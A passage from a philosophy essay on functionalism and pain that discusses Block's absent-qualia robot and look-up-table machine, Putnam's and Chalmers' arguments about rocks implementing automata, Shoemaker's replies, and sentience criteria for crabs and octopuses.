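In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block supports the separation with a story about identical twins. At birth, a surgeon gives one of them lenses that make red things look the way green things normally look, and vice versa. Both grow up calling fire hydrants red and grass green, and by age 21 they are functionally equivalent. Yet there is some reason to think that hydrants look to one as grass looks to the other. Block can't construct a similar story about beliefs. If the twins held opposite beliefs, they would surely act differently in some possible situation. He suspects that beliefs depend on functional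 organization in a way that qualia don't, and that qualia may lie outside psychology altogether.

Dennett would ask what difference the extra component makes. He imagines someone who fits his diagram but supposedly lacks real pain. This person would beg for aspirin, describe his relief and believe that he had been suffering, and Dennett would be reluctant to tell him he was lucky to lack real pain. Block can accept that qualia have effects. In humans, the quale might be a physical feature of the brain that helps cause the begging, while in a machine a different component might do the same job without feeling like anything.

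It is tempting to say that morphine removes the role and leaves the quale, which would make it a neat illustration of Block's view. But the hurting of pain is itself a quale, and these patients say that it is the hurting that has gone. The sensory side and the unpleasant side of pain each seem to have both a feeling and a role:

| | How it feels | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensory side** | Burning or throbbing, in the left foot | Lets the person locate the pain and compare it with others |
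| **Unpleasant side** | Hurting, and being hard to bear | Makes the person seek relief and give up other goals |

Morphine seems to remove one component of pain, both its feeling and its role, whereas the supposed case of absent qualia removes all the feeling and leaves every role in place. So evidence that people can have pains they don't mind is not evidence that a whole functional role can exist without feeling. It does suggest that treating pain as a single state with a single role is too coarse. And if pain has several qualia as well as several roles, Block's view doesn't settle how many of those qualia the morphine patient must keep to be in pain.

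Pain asymbolia, which brain damage can cause, looks like another case where the bottom row is missing if the patients' pains have lost their unpleasantness. The Blums' model also includes another explanation, that the patients no longer experience the pain as their own, in which case the pain itself may be intact. Some philosophers defend a related view, that these patients have lost a general concern for their own bodies, and point out that they can also be indifferent to threats that cause no pain. On that view, the condition shows how much pain's usual role depends on caring about one's body, which no diagram of pain signals alone would include.

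The philosopher Jennifer Corns draws a more radical conclusion from such dissociations. As SelfAwarePatterns reports, she denies that pain is simply an emotional response to a threat attached to a bodily sensation, because one can occur without the other. She rejects Dennett's sweeping attack on the concept and defends "scientific eliminativism", the view that pains are real but science shouldn't treat pain as a single kind of thing. If she is right, the natural kind that Dennett wanted brain scientists to look for doesn't exist.

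### Judging pain in crabs and octopuses

Animals can't report a pain they don't mind, and lawmakers have to make decisions before a theory is finished. In 2020 the British government asked a group of researchers whether animal welfare law should cover octopuses, crabs and their relatives. One of them explained in an article for the LSE (2023) that seeing whether an animal avoids injury isn't enough, because it might do so by reflex. The group's report, *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch and colleagues, 2021), uses eight criteria. *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* (Crump, Browning and colleagues, 2022) presents them as a general framework. The table's last column is an invented comparison with what a hobbyist could build.

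| Criterion | What an animal needs | What a simple device could have |
|---|---|---|
| Nociception | Receptors for harmful stimuli | A heat sensor |
| Sensory integration | Brain regions that combine information from different senses | A chip that reads the heat sensor and a camera |
| Integrated nociception | A pathway from the receptors to those regions | A wire |
| Analgesia | Responses to harm that change under painkillers or anaesthetics | A button that blocks the sensor's signal |
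| Motivational trade-offs | Behaviour that balances harm against other needs | Two numbers added together |
| Flexible self-protection | Guarding or tending the injured place | A sensor for each patch of skin, and an arm to cover it |
| Associative learning | Learning that one thing predicts harm | A stored value for each warning signal |
| Analgesia preference | Seeking out painkillers when injured | A stored value for pressing the button |

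The learning rule from the hot-plate arm is enough to meet the last criterion, even though that criterion sounds the hardest to fake, since an injured animal that seeks out a painkiller seems to want relief. Suppose pressing the button always gives a result of −0.1, because it uses battery power, and prevents the −1 that a damaged patch would otherwise give at that step. Not pressing then gives −1 when the device is damaged and 0 when it is undamaged. If the device keeps separate values for the two conditions and tries both actions a few times in each, it will learn to press the button only when it is damaged.

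A simple device could meet all four behavioural criteria, from trade-offs to the preference for relief. Whether it meets the other four depends on how literally we read them. If "brain region" means nerve tissue and "painkiller" means a drug that acts on nerves, no electronic device qualifies, but this reading makes the criteria partly about what a creature is made of. If any part with the same function counts, the device could meet all eight.

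These criteria, like the fourteen indicator properties, are only meant as evidence, so the device is not a counterexample. Crump and colleagues are confident that true crabs meet five of the criteria, which they call strong evidence, and that anomurans (the group that includes hermit crabs), lobsters and crayfish meet three. In a later update, Schnell and colleagues credit octopuses with seven, cuttlefish and squid with four, and nautiluses with one.

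A low score mostly reflects a lack of research on the animal. *Invertebrate sentience and sustainable seafood* reports no clear evidence that any of these animals fails a criterion, and notes that researchers have barely studied shrimps. The group therefore recommended treating all cephalopods and decapods as sentient, including those with low scores.

The criteria also avoid a problem in Dennett's account. He argued that pain requires interpretation, which he placed in the neocortex, and he conceded that the pain of animals without a neocortex must be very different from ours. Crabs have no neocortex, but they can have regions that combine information from several senses.

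An injured crab that prefers a painkiller is better evidence of pain than a device built to press a button. We already know why the device presses the button, and pain isn't part of the explanation, whereas pain is one of the likelier explanations of the crab's behaviour. But this can't be the whole difference. Biologists may one day explain the crab's behaviour just as completely in terms of its nerve cells, and that alone wouldn't show that the crab had never suffered.

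## Long descriptions that are cheaply satisfied

A functionalist can try to exclude the "ouch" machine, or the device with the painkiller button, by asking for a longer description with more states and more conditions. But even a description as long as a complete account of a person can be true of something that does almost nothing. Such a system can be enormous, like the line of 10^10 neurons, and still seem no closer to feeling pain. Block and Putnam each found ways to construct such a system.

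### A stored reply to every remark

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Some behaviourists defined intelligence, meaning the ability to think at all, as the ability to pass this test. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* improves their definition before attacking it. The improved version defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

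The usual counterexamples to behaviourism don't work well for intelligence. Putnam's perfect pretenders can fake pain, but it is hard to see how anything could fake intelligence perfectly without being intelligent. Block's 1981 paper describes a machine that behaves intelligently without being intelligent.

Block starts from the fact that people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. A large team of programmers goes through them all and keeps those in which every second sentence is a sensible reply. To make the replies consistent, the programmers might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of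 one of them.

Block also describes a more compact version in the form of a tree. The programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each remark that could come next, and so on. If the judge opens with "Do you like tea?", the stored reply might be "Only with lemon." Below that reply is a branch for each thing the judge might type next, such as "Why lemon?" or "I prefer coffee". The machine only has to keep track of its place in the tree.

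Block says this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun. He compares it to a man called Jones who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. Block thinks the machine is unintelligent because all it does is look things up, not because its replies came from people. He thinks it would be equally stupid if it had come together by a cosmic accident.

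The method also works for a whole body. Block argues that rounding off the signals to our sense organs finely enough would make no difference to us. With the signals rounded, a creature can receive only a finite number of sequences of stimuli in an hour, and programmers could store a movement for each in a table. A robot with such a table could limp on an injured leg, go hungry to avoid a shock and beg for aspirin. It would meet all four behavioural criteria for pain in crabs, and any others that anyone could test within the hour.

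### How large the table would be

Block takes from the psychologist George Miller an estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. He then supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. The number of possible conversations is

> (10^15)^100 = 10^1500

The tree is smaller because it stores only one reply to each remark. If the judge types half of the 100 sentences, the tree has (10^15)^50 = 10^750 complete branches. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

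McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, makes a more careful estimate. He lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly in the 10,000 commonest words, with a little room for invented words and punctuation. That allows roughly 10^367 different remarks at each turn. Over fifty turns this comes to (10^367)^50, or 10^18,350. (McDermott gives 10^17,500, but neither table would fit in the universe.)

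Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because the behaviourist is making a claim about what intelligence is, and a possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. But the size of the table matters if we treat behaviour only as evidence, because nothing we ever meet will use a complete table to hold a long conversation or nurse an injury in a thousand different situations. So rich and flexible behaviour remains a good sign of rich inner organization, though not a guarantee of it.

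### Many states and very little organization

The look-up machine has a different state for every place in the tree. If complexity were the number of states, the machine would be far more complex than a human being could show himself to be in an hour. But it does the same thing in every state, which is to wait for a remark, print the stored reply and move to the next state. It never returns to an earlier state, and nothing in one branch affects another.

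Suppose the judge mentions that her name is Ann and asks about it half an hour later. A person would learn the name once and could use that memory in any later conversation. The machine doesn't keep the name in any single place, so programmers have to write "Ann" separately into every later branch where the question might come up, then do the same for "Michio" and every other name. The robot's table would treat an injury the same way. When a person has a sore foot, one lasting state affects how they walk, sleep and do arithmetic, while the robot needs a separate entry for each limp and each mistake.

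Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He says the machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, but admits he can't say much about what this richness is. He doesn't think his view is chauvinist, because he allows that Martians could be intelligent while processing information very differently from us. He excludes only processing as elementary as the machine's.

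Dennett objected that intelligence is partly the ability to avoid this explosion of possibilities, so the definition should exclude any machine that searches a table of this size. Block points out that this condition concerns inner processing and so departs from behaviourism. He also finds the condition ambiguous. If a system only has to delay the explosion long enough, some version of his machine might do so in a short test. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, humans may fail too, since our methods might also break down on long enough problems.

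McDermott defends the machine itself. Suppose psychologists had a program that accurately modelled Aunt Bertha's mind. In an hour it could go through only a finite number of states, so an automatic procedure could rewrite it as a table that gives the same replies. McDermott regards the table as an "optimized" version of the program and thinks we should grant it whatever mental states we would grant the original. This answers the complaint that the machine merely repeats its programmers' thoughts, because nobody has to think up the replies. But the table keeps only the results of what the program does. If Aunt Bertha's memory of a name had affected her mood and her next remark, the table would contain the remark without the memory or the mood. McDermott also sets felt experience aside, so his argument isn't meant to show that the table could feel pain.

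### The economy of Bolivia

Unlike the look-up robot, Block's next example, from *Troubles with Functionalism*, has no body that can be hurt. He asks how a functional description should identify inputs and outputs. If they are signals in nerves, as Putnam and many psychofunctionalists supposed, no creature or machine without nerves can satisfy the description. One way to avoid this chauvinism is to number the inputs and outputs without saying what they are, as functionalists already do with inner states.

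The Coke machine shows how different the systems that satisfy such a description can be. Once its table replaces coins and Cokes with labels such as "input 1" and "output 1", a lamp that flashes at every second press of a button satisfies the squares for nickels, with the press as "input 1" and the flash as "output 1".

Block imagines a wealthy sheik who gains control of Bolivia's economy and makes it functionally equivalent to himself. Money flowing in and out serves as the inputs and outputs. For the inner states he can choose any economic quantities, such as the fifth time derivative of the balance of payments. He sets up financial rules that match his own machine table. If stubbing his toe would move him from one state to another, the payment that corresponds to a stubbed toe has to move the economy between the corresponding states. Block takes it as given that Bolivia's economy could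 not have mental states, "no matter how it is distorted by powerful hobbyists".

The sheik would have to do an enormous amount of work, because every entry in his table has to hold, including those for payments that nobody ever makes. But the connection with the world is easy to make, because the payment that matches a stubbed toe doesn't have to damage anything. Requiring damage wouldn't help much, since the sheik could choose ruinous debts as Bolivia's injuries.

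The obvious remedy, describing inputs and outputs physically, would exclude some creatures that we can easily imagine having minds. Commonsense functionalists mention movements of arms and legs, but a creature with a mind might be snake-like or communicate by magnetic fields. A list of alternatives could cover every species that ever exists, but it would leave out creatures that might have existed and would not explain what all these creatures have in common. Functionalists reject the brain-state theorist's lists for the same reasons. Descriptions like "punching the offending person" would bring back the circularity that Armstrong wanted to avoid.

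Block doubts that any physical description could do better. In his example, someone is so badly burned that she communicates best through the electrical activity of her brain. She sends Morse code by thinking exciting thoughts, which her listeners read as dots, and dull thoughts, which they read as dashes. Other people could reply by stimulating her brain so that she sees long and short afterimages, and her brain would then be part of her equipment for both input and output.

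If functionalists are right that no physical property is common to every form a thought could take, then none is common to every form of an output that consists partly of thoughts. So any physical description of outputs will exclude some creatures with minds or include some things without them. Block calls this a burden-of-proof argument, not a conclusive one. He challenges functionalists to suggest a description that works, just as they challenged brain-state theorists.

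The argument does more damage to the claim that a functional description is necessary for pain than to the claim that it is sufficient. A functionalist who wants only a sufficient condition can require that the system's inputs and outputs pass through human nerves. This excludes Bolivia. It also excludes the magnetic creature, but that isn't a problem, because the creature could satisfy some other sufficient condition. The sheik, however, could then connect his banks to the nerves of a human body. If we still think that nothing in the resulting system feels pain, our doubt is about something other than the inputs and outputs.

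### How a rock goes through the states of a machine

Putnam himself turned against functionalism. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, he argued that every ordinary physical system realizes every finite automaton that has no inputs. A finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of states, like those listed in a machine table. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the proof and replies to it.

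Turing gave a convenient example of a machine, a wheel that clicks through three positions in order. Call them A, B and C. The wheel also has a brake, which we can ignore for now, so A always leads to B, B to C, and C back to A. To show that a rock realizes this machine from 12:00 to 12:06, Putnam would reason as follows:

1. The rock's total physical state never repeats exactly, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it.
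2. We can therefore divide the six minutes into six stages. Let r1 be the range of total states the rock passes through in the first minute, r2 the range for the second, and so on. These ranges don't overlap.
3. We define A as "r1 or r4", B as "r2 or r5", and C as "r3 or r6".

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | r5 | r6 |
| **Machine** | A | B | C | A | B | C |

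The rock has now gone through the machine's three states in the right order. The pairing would work for any number of states. If a person were an automaton without inputs, we could pair the rock's stages with the person's states in the same way, and the rock would be in pain whenever the person was.

Putnam's argument is more careful than the bucket of water case because he tries to show that each state causes the next. He argues that someone who knew the rock's state in one minute, and everything acting on it from then on, could work out its state in the next. Chalmers answers that the later influences are not part of the first state. If someone had kicked the rock at 12:03, it might never have entered r4. The rock's transitions just happened to occur, so they lack the reliability that a machine's transitions must have.

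A machine may also have states that it never enters on a given day. Suppose ours has two more states, D and E, which lead to each other and which it can't reach from A. Any system that realizes this machine must have a condition that counts as D, and it must be true that the system would go into E if it were ever in that condition. Putnam's pairing doesn't match any condition of the rock with D.

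### A clock and a dial

Both faults are easy to repair, as Chalmers shows. First we need a clock, meaning any part that goes reliably through a series of states whatever happens around it. We also need a dial, a part that stays wherever someone sets it. Many ordinary objects contain both, since a mark on a rock can serve as a dial. We then pair the machine's states with the combined positions of the clock and the dial:

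| Clock position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dial at 1** | A | B | C | A | B | C |
| **Dial at 2** | D | E | D | E | D | E |

Every conditional is now true. The dial is at 1, but if someone had set it to 2, the system would have gone from D to E and back. If the clock never runs out, this system realizes the whole machine. So requiring the right conditionals to be true excludes the bucket, but it doesn't exclude a clock and a dial.

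Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs were never good models of a mind, because they can only follow a fixed path, like a wind-up toy. Even if a person's life happened to follow one path, she would have acted differently if her surroundings had been different. A machine with inputs likewise has to respond to what it receives.

But a similar trick works for machines with inputs, if we take a device that already gives the right outputs and add a record of every input it has received. Suppose a vending machine gives the right Cokes and change, and also prints a list of the coins put into it. We can call the list S2 whenever the coins on it leave five cents paid towards the next Coke, and S1 otherwise. The lists "nickel" and "dime, nickel" then count as S2, while "nickel, nickel" counts as S1. If the list counts as S2 and someone inserts a dime, the machine gives a Coke and a nickel,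 and the longer list counts as S1. All four squares hold, whatever mechanism works out the change.

Chalmers gives a more troubling example. One machine prints zero whatever number it receives. Another performs a long calculation to test whether the number is prime, then prints zero either way. If we add an input record and a dial to the first machine, it realizes the second machine's table without doing any of the calculation.

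The look-up robot has the same advantage, because its place in the tree records everything that has happened to it. We can group all the places where a person with that history would be in pain and hungry, and call them one state. The robot then realizes the person's machine table for as long as the tree lasts. It is therefore a problem for Putnam's early functionalism as well as for behaviourism. If pain is whatever satisfies the right squares of the table, a record of past inputs can be enough for pain, provided that the outputs are right.

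### States made of separate parts

According to Chalmers, the mistake is to treat a state as a single item with no structure. He proposes a combinatorial state automaton, whose total state is a list of the states of its parts:

> [S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ]

Each part has a rule that determines its next state from the current states of the parts and the inputs. A physical system realizes the automaton only if each part corresponds to a separate region of the system and the regions would affect one another as the rules require, whatever combination of states they were in.

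An invented device has three parts. One keeps a record of damage, one directs a camera to the damaged place and one makes the device limp. Each part can be on or off, so the whole device has eight possible states. The limp comes on if the damage record and the camera were both on a moment ago. Lists of past inputs can be grouped into eight kinds, one for each state of the whole device. But a list has no separate piece for the damage record that we could change, while leaving the camera's piece alone, to see the effect on the limp.

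Getting round this with three lists, one for each part, would require the lists to grow very quickly. If each list recorded only its own past and the inputs, the limp could not respond to a change in the damage record. Each list would therefore have to copy all three at every step, roughly tripling in length each time. After 100 steps it would be 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, times its original length. A model of a brain would have far more than three parts, and Chalmers calculates that its lists would reach the limits of the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's activity.

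Chalmers admits that his account is imperfect because the growing lists are still logically possible. He thinks a better definition would exclude them, perhaps by requiring the same kind of mechanism to underlie every instance of a rule. The requirement of separate regions may also be too strict. A computer often moves a stored number from one part of its memory to another, so a single part of the program can be in different places at different times.

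Separate parts also remove the difficulty that Putnam's table states had with someone who is both hungry and in pain. If hunger and pain involve different parts, they can occur together and affect each other.

### Bishop's argument that computers can't feel pain

Bishop (2009), in *Why Computers Can't Feel Pain*, tries to revive the argument about the rock. His examples are about seeing red, but he means the argument to cover every felt state, so we can restate it for pain. Suppose a robot feels pain because of the program it is running, and for one minute its damage sensor sends an unchanging signal. During that minute the program goes through a fixed series of states, as Turing's wheel does when we know in advance whether the brake will be on. The milometer of a moving car also goes through a series of states, and Putnam's pairing matches the program's states to the milometer's. If going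 through this series is enough for the robot to feel pain, the milometer must feel pain too, and so must a rock. Bishop thinks it is more reasonable to conclude that no computer feels anything.

Chalmers answers that, unlike the robot, the milometer would have done the same whatever the damage sensor had detected. Bishop had already replied to this in *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002). He deletes the branches of the robot's program that it doesn't follow on the fixed input, one by one, until only a fixed sequence of instructions is left. If the robot felt something before the deletions and nothing after them, then deleting instructions that were never going to run must have changed what it felt. Bishop finds this implausible. In the later paper he supports the argument with a principle from the philosopher Tim Maudlin, that two systems with exactly the same physical activity over a period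 have the same experiences during it.

According to Bishop, the philosopher Ron Chrisley objected that the deletions do change the activity. The original computer has to carry out a test at each branch, such as whether the sensor's reading is zero, and the clockwork version doesn't. Bishop responds that compilers, which translate a program into instructions for the machine, often remove a test if they can work out its result in advance. If removing tests could remove a feeling, whether a robot felt anything might depend on which compiler the engineer had used.

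A functionalist can accept this consequence, because a compiler can change how a program's inner states are related without changing its outputs, and functionalists think those relations matter. If a compiler were given every input in advance, it could replace the program with a list of motor commands. A device that played back the list would be no better a candidate for pain than the tape-recorded "ouch". McDermott's optimized Aunt Bertha raises the same problem, because optimization can remove the processes that made the original a candidate for having a mind.

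The deletions are harder to dismiss, because it seems strange that a pain could depend on instructions that never run. But functionalism already has this consequence, as the Coke machine with the jammed dime slot showed. Someone who can't accept this about pain could instead require that the right parts actually affect one another while the pain lasts. The clockwork robot might still meet this requirement, because its processor keeps reading and changing the numbers in its memory, but nothing in the milometer plays the role of the robot's damage record or camera. So Bishop may be right about unused branches and still need another argument to get from the clockwork robot to the rock.

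Bishop also argues that what a system computes depends on how an observer interprets it. He describes a circuit that outputs five volts when both its inputs are at five volts, and zero volts otherwise. The circuit computes AND if five volts means "true", and OR if zero volts does. But only the labels differ, as they did for the two toy arms, and the output depends on the inputs in the same way under both. Chalmers agrees that one object can realize many automata. The description would be empty if an object realized every automaton, but he denies that it does.

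### Counting connections instead of states

Complexity can help a functionalist only if it is measured by how many parts of a system can vary separately and how each part's behaviour depends on the others. A machine table can have any number of squares without requiring separate, interdependent parts. Dennett's diagram of pain comes closer to requiring them, because it has separate boxes for the gate, the alarm and the stores of beliefs and desires, with connections running both ways. To realize the diagram in Chalmers's sense, a system would need a separate component for each box, and changing the alarm while leaving the beliefs alone would have to produce the effects that the theory predicts.

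Neither the rock nor the look-up robot could do this. A small machine might, if the description had only a few parts, so the functionalist also has to say which parts and connections matter for pain. Chalmers describes his account of realization as the easier half of the problem. The other half is to show that minds arise from the causal organization such a description captures.

Bolivia might still qualify. The sheik could set up a separate fund for every neuron in his brain, with rules that made each fund's balance depend on the other funds in the same way that each neuron's activity depends on the other neurons. He would need tens of billions of funds, and his economy would then have the same causal structure as his brain.

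## The robot with little men in its head

Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* also describes a robot that, unlike Bolivia, has a body and looks exactly like you from the outside. The robot realizes a machine table that describes you completely, so a functionalist can't object that the description is too short.

The robot's head is hollow. Nerves from its sense organs run to a bank of lights inside the head, and a set of buttons drives the nerves to its muscles. A card on a notice board shows a letter for the table's current state. The head also contains a crowd of little men, each in charge of one square of the table.

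*Troubles with Functionalism* describes the man whose square covers state G and input 17. To connect the example with pain, suppose light 17 signals a stubbed toe and button 191 produces a wince.

1. The card reads G. All the men with a G square, who call themselves G-men, start watching the lights.
2. Light 17 comes on. Only one G-man has a square for that light.
3. He presses button 191, and the robot winces.
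4. He replaces the G on the board with an M. The G-men can now rest while the M-men watch for the next light.

This G-man rarely gets a turn. He doesn't need to know that the light has anything to do with a toe, and he couldn't work it out from his instructions, which use only the labels G, 17, M and 191. The men who never get a turn also matter, because if one of them fell asleep, the robot would no longer realize your table, just as the Coke machine with the jammed dime slot didn't realize its own.

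In *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, Block (1980) describes a robot that a single man could run. The man keeps track of the current state on a blackboard and looks up what to do next in your whole machine table, which is posted on the wall. If you have a nasty headache and are calling for aspirin, the robot calls for aspirin too. The man needn't have a headache, and Block asks why we should suppose that the system he belongs to has one.

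### The absent qualia argument

Let Q be a particular feeling, such as your headache, and let T be the state in the table that functionalists identify with it. The argument is:

1. If functionalism is true, having Q and being in T are the same thing.
2. A robot that realizes your table can be in T.
3. The robot feels nothing, so it doesn't have Q.
4. Therefore having Q and being in T are not the same thing, and functionalism is false.

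The conclusion follows from the premises, and the way the robot works guarantees premise 2, so the argument depends on premise 3. Block says there is a prima facie doubt about whether the robot feels anything, but he doesn't claim to have proved the premise. A prima facie doubt is one we should take seriously until someone gives us a reason not to. If he is right, there is the same doubt about whether Q is T.

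Joseph Levine restates the argument in *Materialism and Qualia* with "F" standing for any complete functional description of pain. Nobody knows what F would contain, but we know roughly what form it would take. The robot is harder for a functionalist to deal with than the "ouch" machine, because adding a clause to F only changes the little men's instructions. Putnam's ban on pain-feeling parts might exclude the robot, but the ban has its own problems.

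In the 1980 paper, Block says that he isn't using the robot to show that functionalism has a special difficulty with qualia, because the robot seems to lack thoughts as well. Some functionalists can use this point to defend their view. *Functionalism, Homunculi-Heads, and Absent Qualia* (1983) points out that if pain requires beliefs and desires and the robot has none, the robot doesn't meet the definition of pain and can't be a counterexample to it. But this defense works only if the definition keeps the words "belief" and "desire". A Ramsey sentence replaces them with variables, and the robot has states that fit the variables.

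Block also doesn't expect the example to convince anyone that absent qualia are possible, since intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate. In *Troubles with Functionalism* he relies instead on a rule about the burden of proof. Under this rule, we should not accept a doctrine with an absurd consequence if nothing else supports that consequence, nobody can explain the absurdity away, and we had no good reason to believe the doctrine to begin with. So a functionalist could answer him by giving an independent reason to think the robot feels something, explaining why this only seems absurd, or making a good argument for functionalism.

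### Why trust the doubt?

Intuitions are often wrong. "The horse raced past the barn fell" sounds ungrammatical until one sees that it means "The horse that was raced past the barn fell." Block admits that intuitions about minds are especially suspect, because the brain, a "hunk of quivering gray stuff," seems no better suited to having feelings than a crowd of little men. An argument from intuition against the robot therefore seems to apply to brains too.

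Block replies that we know brains can have qualia, even though we can't explain how, because we know that we have both. In a note he compares this with the case of the biologist Haldane, who argued persuasively that no conceivable physical mechanism could copy genes. Haldane was right about what people could conceive at the time, but he wrongly concluded that the mechanism wasn't physical. Block uses the story to explain why brains puzzle us, but it also counts against trusting our intuition about the robot. Perhaps we can't see how the little men's work could constitute a headache only because we lack the concepts.

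Block also points out that the robot's designers built it to mimic us, whereas nobody designed us to mimic anything. Pain is usually the best explanation of a person's screams, but we can explain the robot's screams by its design. He calls the view that such subtle behaviour is enough by itself "crude behaviorism".

This removes a reason to believe that the robot is in pain, but it isn't evidence that the robot feels nothing. Engineers design artificial kidneys to do what real ones do, and the artificial ones do clean blood. *Functionalism, Homunculi-Heads, and Absent Qualia* also suggests that such a system could arise by a freak of nature. Nobody would then have designed its screams, but Block would presumably doubt its pain just as much, so the design can't be the main source of his doubt.

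Michael Tye is more confident than Block. In his review of the 2019 collection *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, Ian Phillips discusses Tye's essay on a version of the robot run by people outside its body. Tye is sure that it would be fine to flay the body while the system was running, or to dismantle the system after an hour. Phillips notes that Tye supports this mainly with the word "surely". He adds that people readily deny full minds to outsiders, so the system's strangeness may bias us against it. We may also be biased the other way, since a face or a lifelike movement easily makes us see a mind where there is none. A robot that looks human but has a crowd inside could trigger either bias, depending on where we look.

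### What if you turned out to be one?

Block imagines an X-ray showing thousands of trained fleas in your head, each responsible for one square of your machine table. You would hardly conclude that you had never had a headache. This seems to be a reason to think that someone with a head full of fleas can have a headache.

*Troubles with Functionalism* considers what would follow if you found fleas in your own head. If introspection doesn't assure you that you have qualia whatever is in your head, finding the fleas should make you doubt your own qualia. If it does, finding them would show that at least one flea-head has qualia. But someone who is certain of his own qualia, and doubts that flea-heads have any, also doubts that he is a flea-head. Block compares the objection to asking a man who doubts that God exists what he would say if he turned out to be God.

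The reply shows that Block's position is consistent, but not that his doubt is strong. Most people would probably give up that doubt after seeing the X-ray, because they would find it easier to believe that fleas can produce headaches than that they had never had a headache. The robot would react to an X-ray of its head just as you would to one of yours, and it would insist that its headaches had always been real, though Block thinks it might be wrong. Shoemaker argued that if the robot could be wrong, we couldn't know that we were right.

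### Could anyone know that the feeling was missing?

Shoemaker (1975) begins *Functionalism and Qualia* by noting that being in pain tends to make people believe they have a pain that feels a certain way, an effect the toy theory left out. A state functionally identical to pain must produce the same belief, so a system with absent qualia would have all the behavioural and introspective evidence of pain that we have.

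Looking inside the system's head wouldn't tell us whether its pain is real. We might find that it lacked some brain state that always accompanies our own pains. But to treat that brain state as a sign of real pain, we would first have to know that our own pains are real, and our evidence for that is the same as the system's evidence that its pains are real. Shoemaker concluded that absent qualia are impossible, because if they were possible, nobody could know that their pains felt like anything, and people do know this.

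Shoemaker assumed only that people can know about the feel of a pain, and that nobody can know about a feature that has no effects. He didn't assume that every meaningful claim can be tested. He also allowed that two people could match functionally and have different colour experiences, as Block's twins seem to, so he didn't claim that a functional description fixes exactly how a state feels.

Block sets out the argument roughly like this:

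1. If absent qualia are possible, the feel of pain is entirely independent of pain's causal powers.
2. Nobody can know about a feature of a mental state that is entirely independent of the state's causal powers.
3. People can know about the feel of pain.
4. Therefore absent qualia are impossible.

Block rejects premise 1. He calls the robot's state "ersatz pain" and compares the robot to an electrical computer that is functionally identical to a hydraulic one. The hydraulic computer depends on its fluid, even though the electrical one works without any. Similarly, the feel of your pain may make you wince, even if a little man makes the robot wince. Block thinks Shoemaker treats qualia like the colours of the wires in a sealed computer, which do nothing and which nobody could discover.

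"Entirely independent" could mean that your own pain could lose its feel and still have all its effects, but this doesn't follow from the possibility of absent qualia. It could also mean that some other state, perhaps in another system, could have the same effects without the feel. That does follow, but only because it is what "absent qualia" means. Premise 2 would then be that you can't know how your pain feels because ersatz pain is possible, but that claim is what Shoemaker needed to show.

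Shoemaker defended his conclusion in *Absent Qualia Are Impossible* (1981). He mainly argues that giving qualia a causal role doesn't solve the problem. Even if the feel of your pain causes your belief about it, ersatz pain would cause the same belief, so introspection couldn't distinguish the two. Whatever made your pain genuine would then be hidden from you, and it wouldn't be what people mean by the feel of a pain. Block's comparison seems weakest here, because the owner of a hydraulic computer can open the case and look for fluid, but a person can check a pain only by having it and forming beliefs about it.

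Shoemaker's case depends on a close connection between feelings and beliefs about them. In *Introspection and Phenomenal Character*, he later called the felt character of experience "self-intimating", meaning that by its nature it makes its owner aware of it, at least if the owner reflects. *Hidden Qualia* questions this. We learned what qualia are from the ones we can introspect, but that doesn't show we can introspect all of them. This is a good objection to the general principle, but it doesn't establish the robot's case, because a hidden quale would be a feeling without a belief about it, while the robot is supposed to have the belief without the feeling.

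*Phenomenal Qualities as Neurofunctional States*, a dissertation, replies more directly. It argues that your beliefs about your own feelings could have a special authority even if your functional twin's beliefs did not. Similarly, people often believe they are awake while dreaming, but few of us conclude that nobody ever knows they are awake. If your belief depends on a real pain and the robot's depends on a little man, you could have knowledge that the robot lacks.

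Block therefore has a good answer to Shoemaker's argument, but it commits him to an odd result. *Functionalism, Homunculi-Heads, and Absent Qualia* imagines Block*, a robot copy of Block who would write the same papers and be just as sure that he had qualia. The philosopher Kent Bach objected that Block* couldn't have the concept of a feeling he never had, but Block* would pass every behavioural and linguistic test for having that concept and fail only a neurophysiological one. The 1983 paper argues that Block can't appeal to that difference without either identifying pain with a kind of physical state or being chauvinist, and that he had already rejected both.

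### Looking at the men instead of the robot

William Lycan, another functionalist, argued that people who deny feelings to the robot are looking at its parts and missing the whole. Block's story makes us picture men watching lights and pressing buttons. None of these men has the robot's headache, just as none of your neurons has yours.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson make a similar point in *Four Challenges to Functionalism* about a version with full-sized people. They imagine an intelligent creature the size of a microbe travelling through a human brain. It would see widely spaced objects exchanging simple signals in no pattern it could make out. Philosophers among such creatures might insist that there was no intelligence there.

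They also mention a Macintosh emulating a Windows machine. The Macintosh operating system can list its own menus but not the ones in the Windows display, although its calculations produce them. One has to query Windows to find out about those. By the same reasoning, asking the little men whether they have a headache does not reveal whether the robot has one.

Lycan had another reason not to be troubled by little men. According to Closer To Truth's *Lycan's Homuncular Functionalism*, he thinks minds themselves are built from simpler "sub-agents", which represent and monitor other states. But the G-men are less connected to one another than those sub-agents are. Each G-man waits for one light and changes one card, and his job doesn't include representing or monitoring what the other men do.

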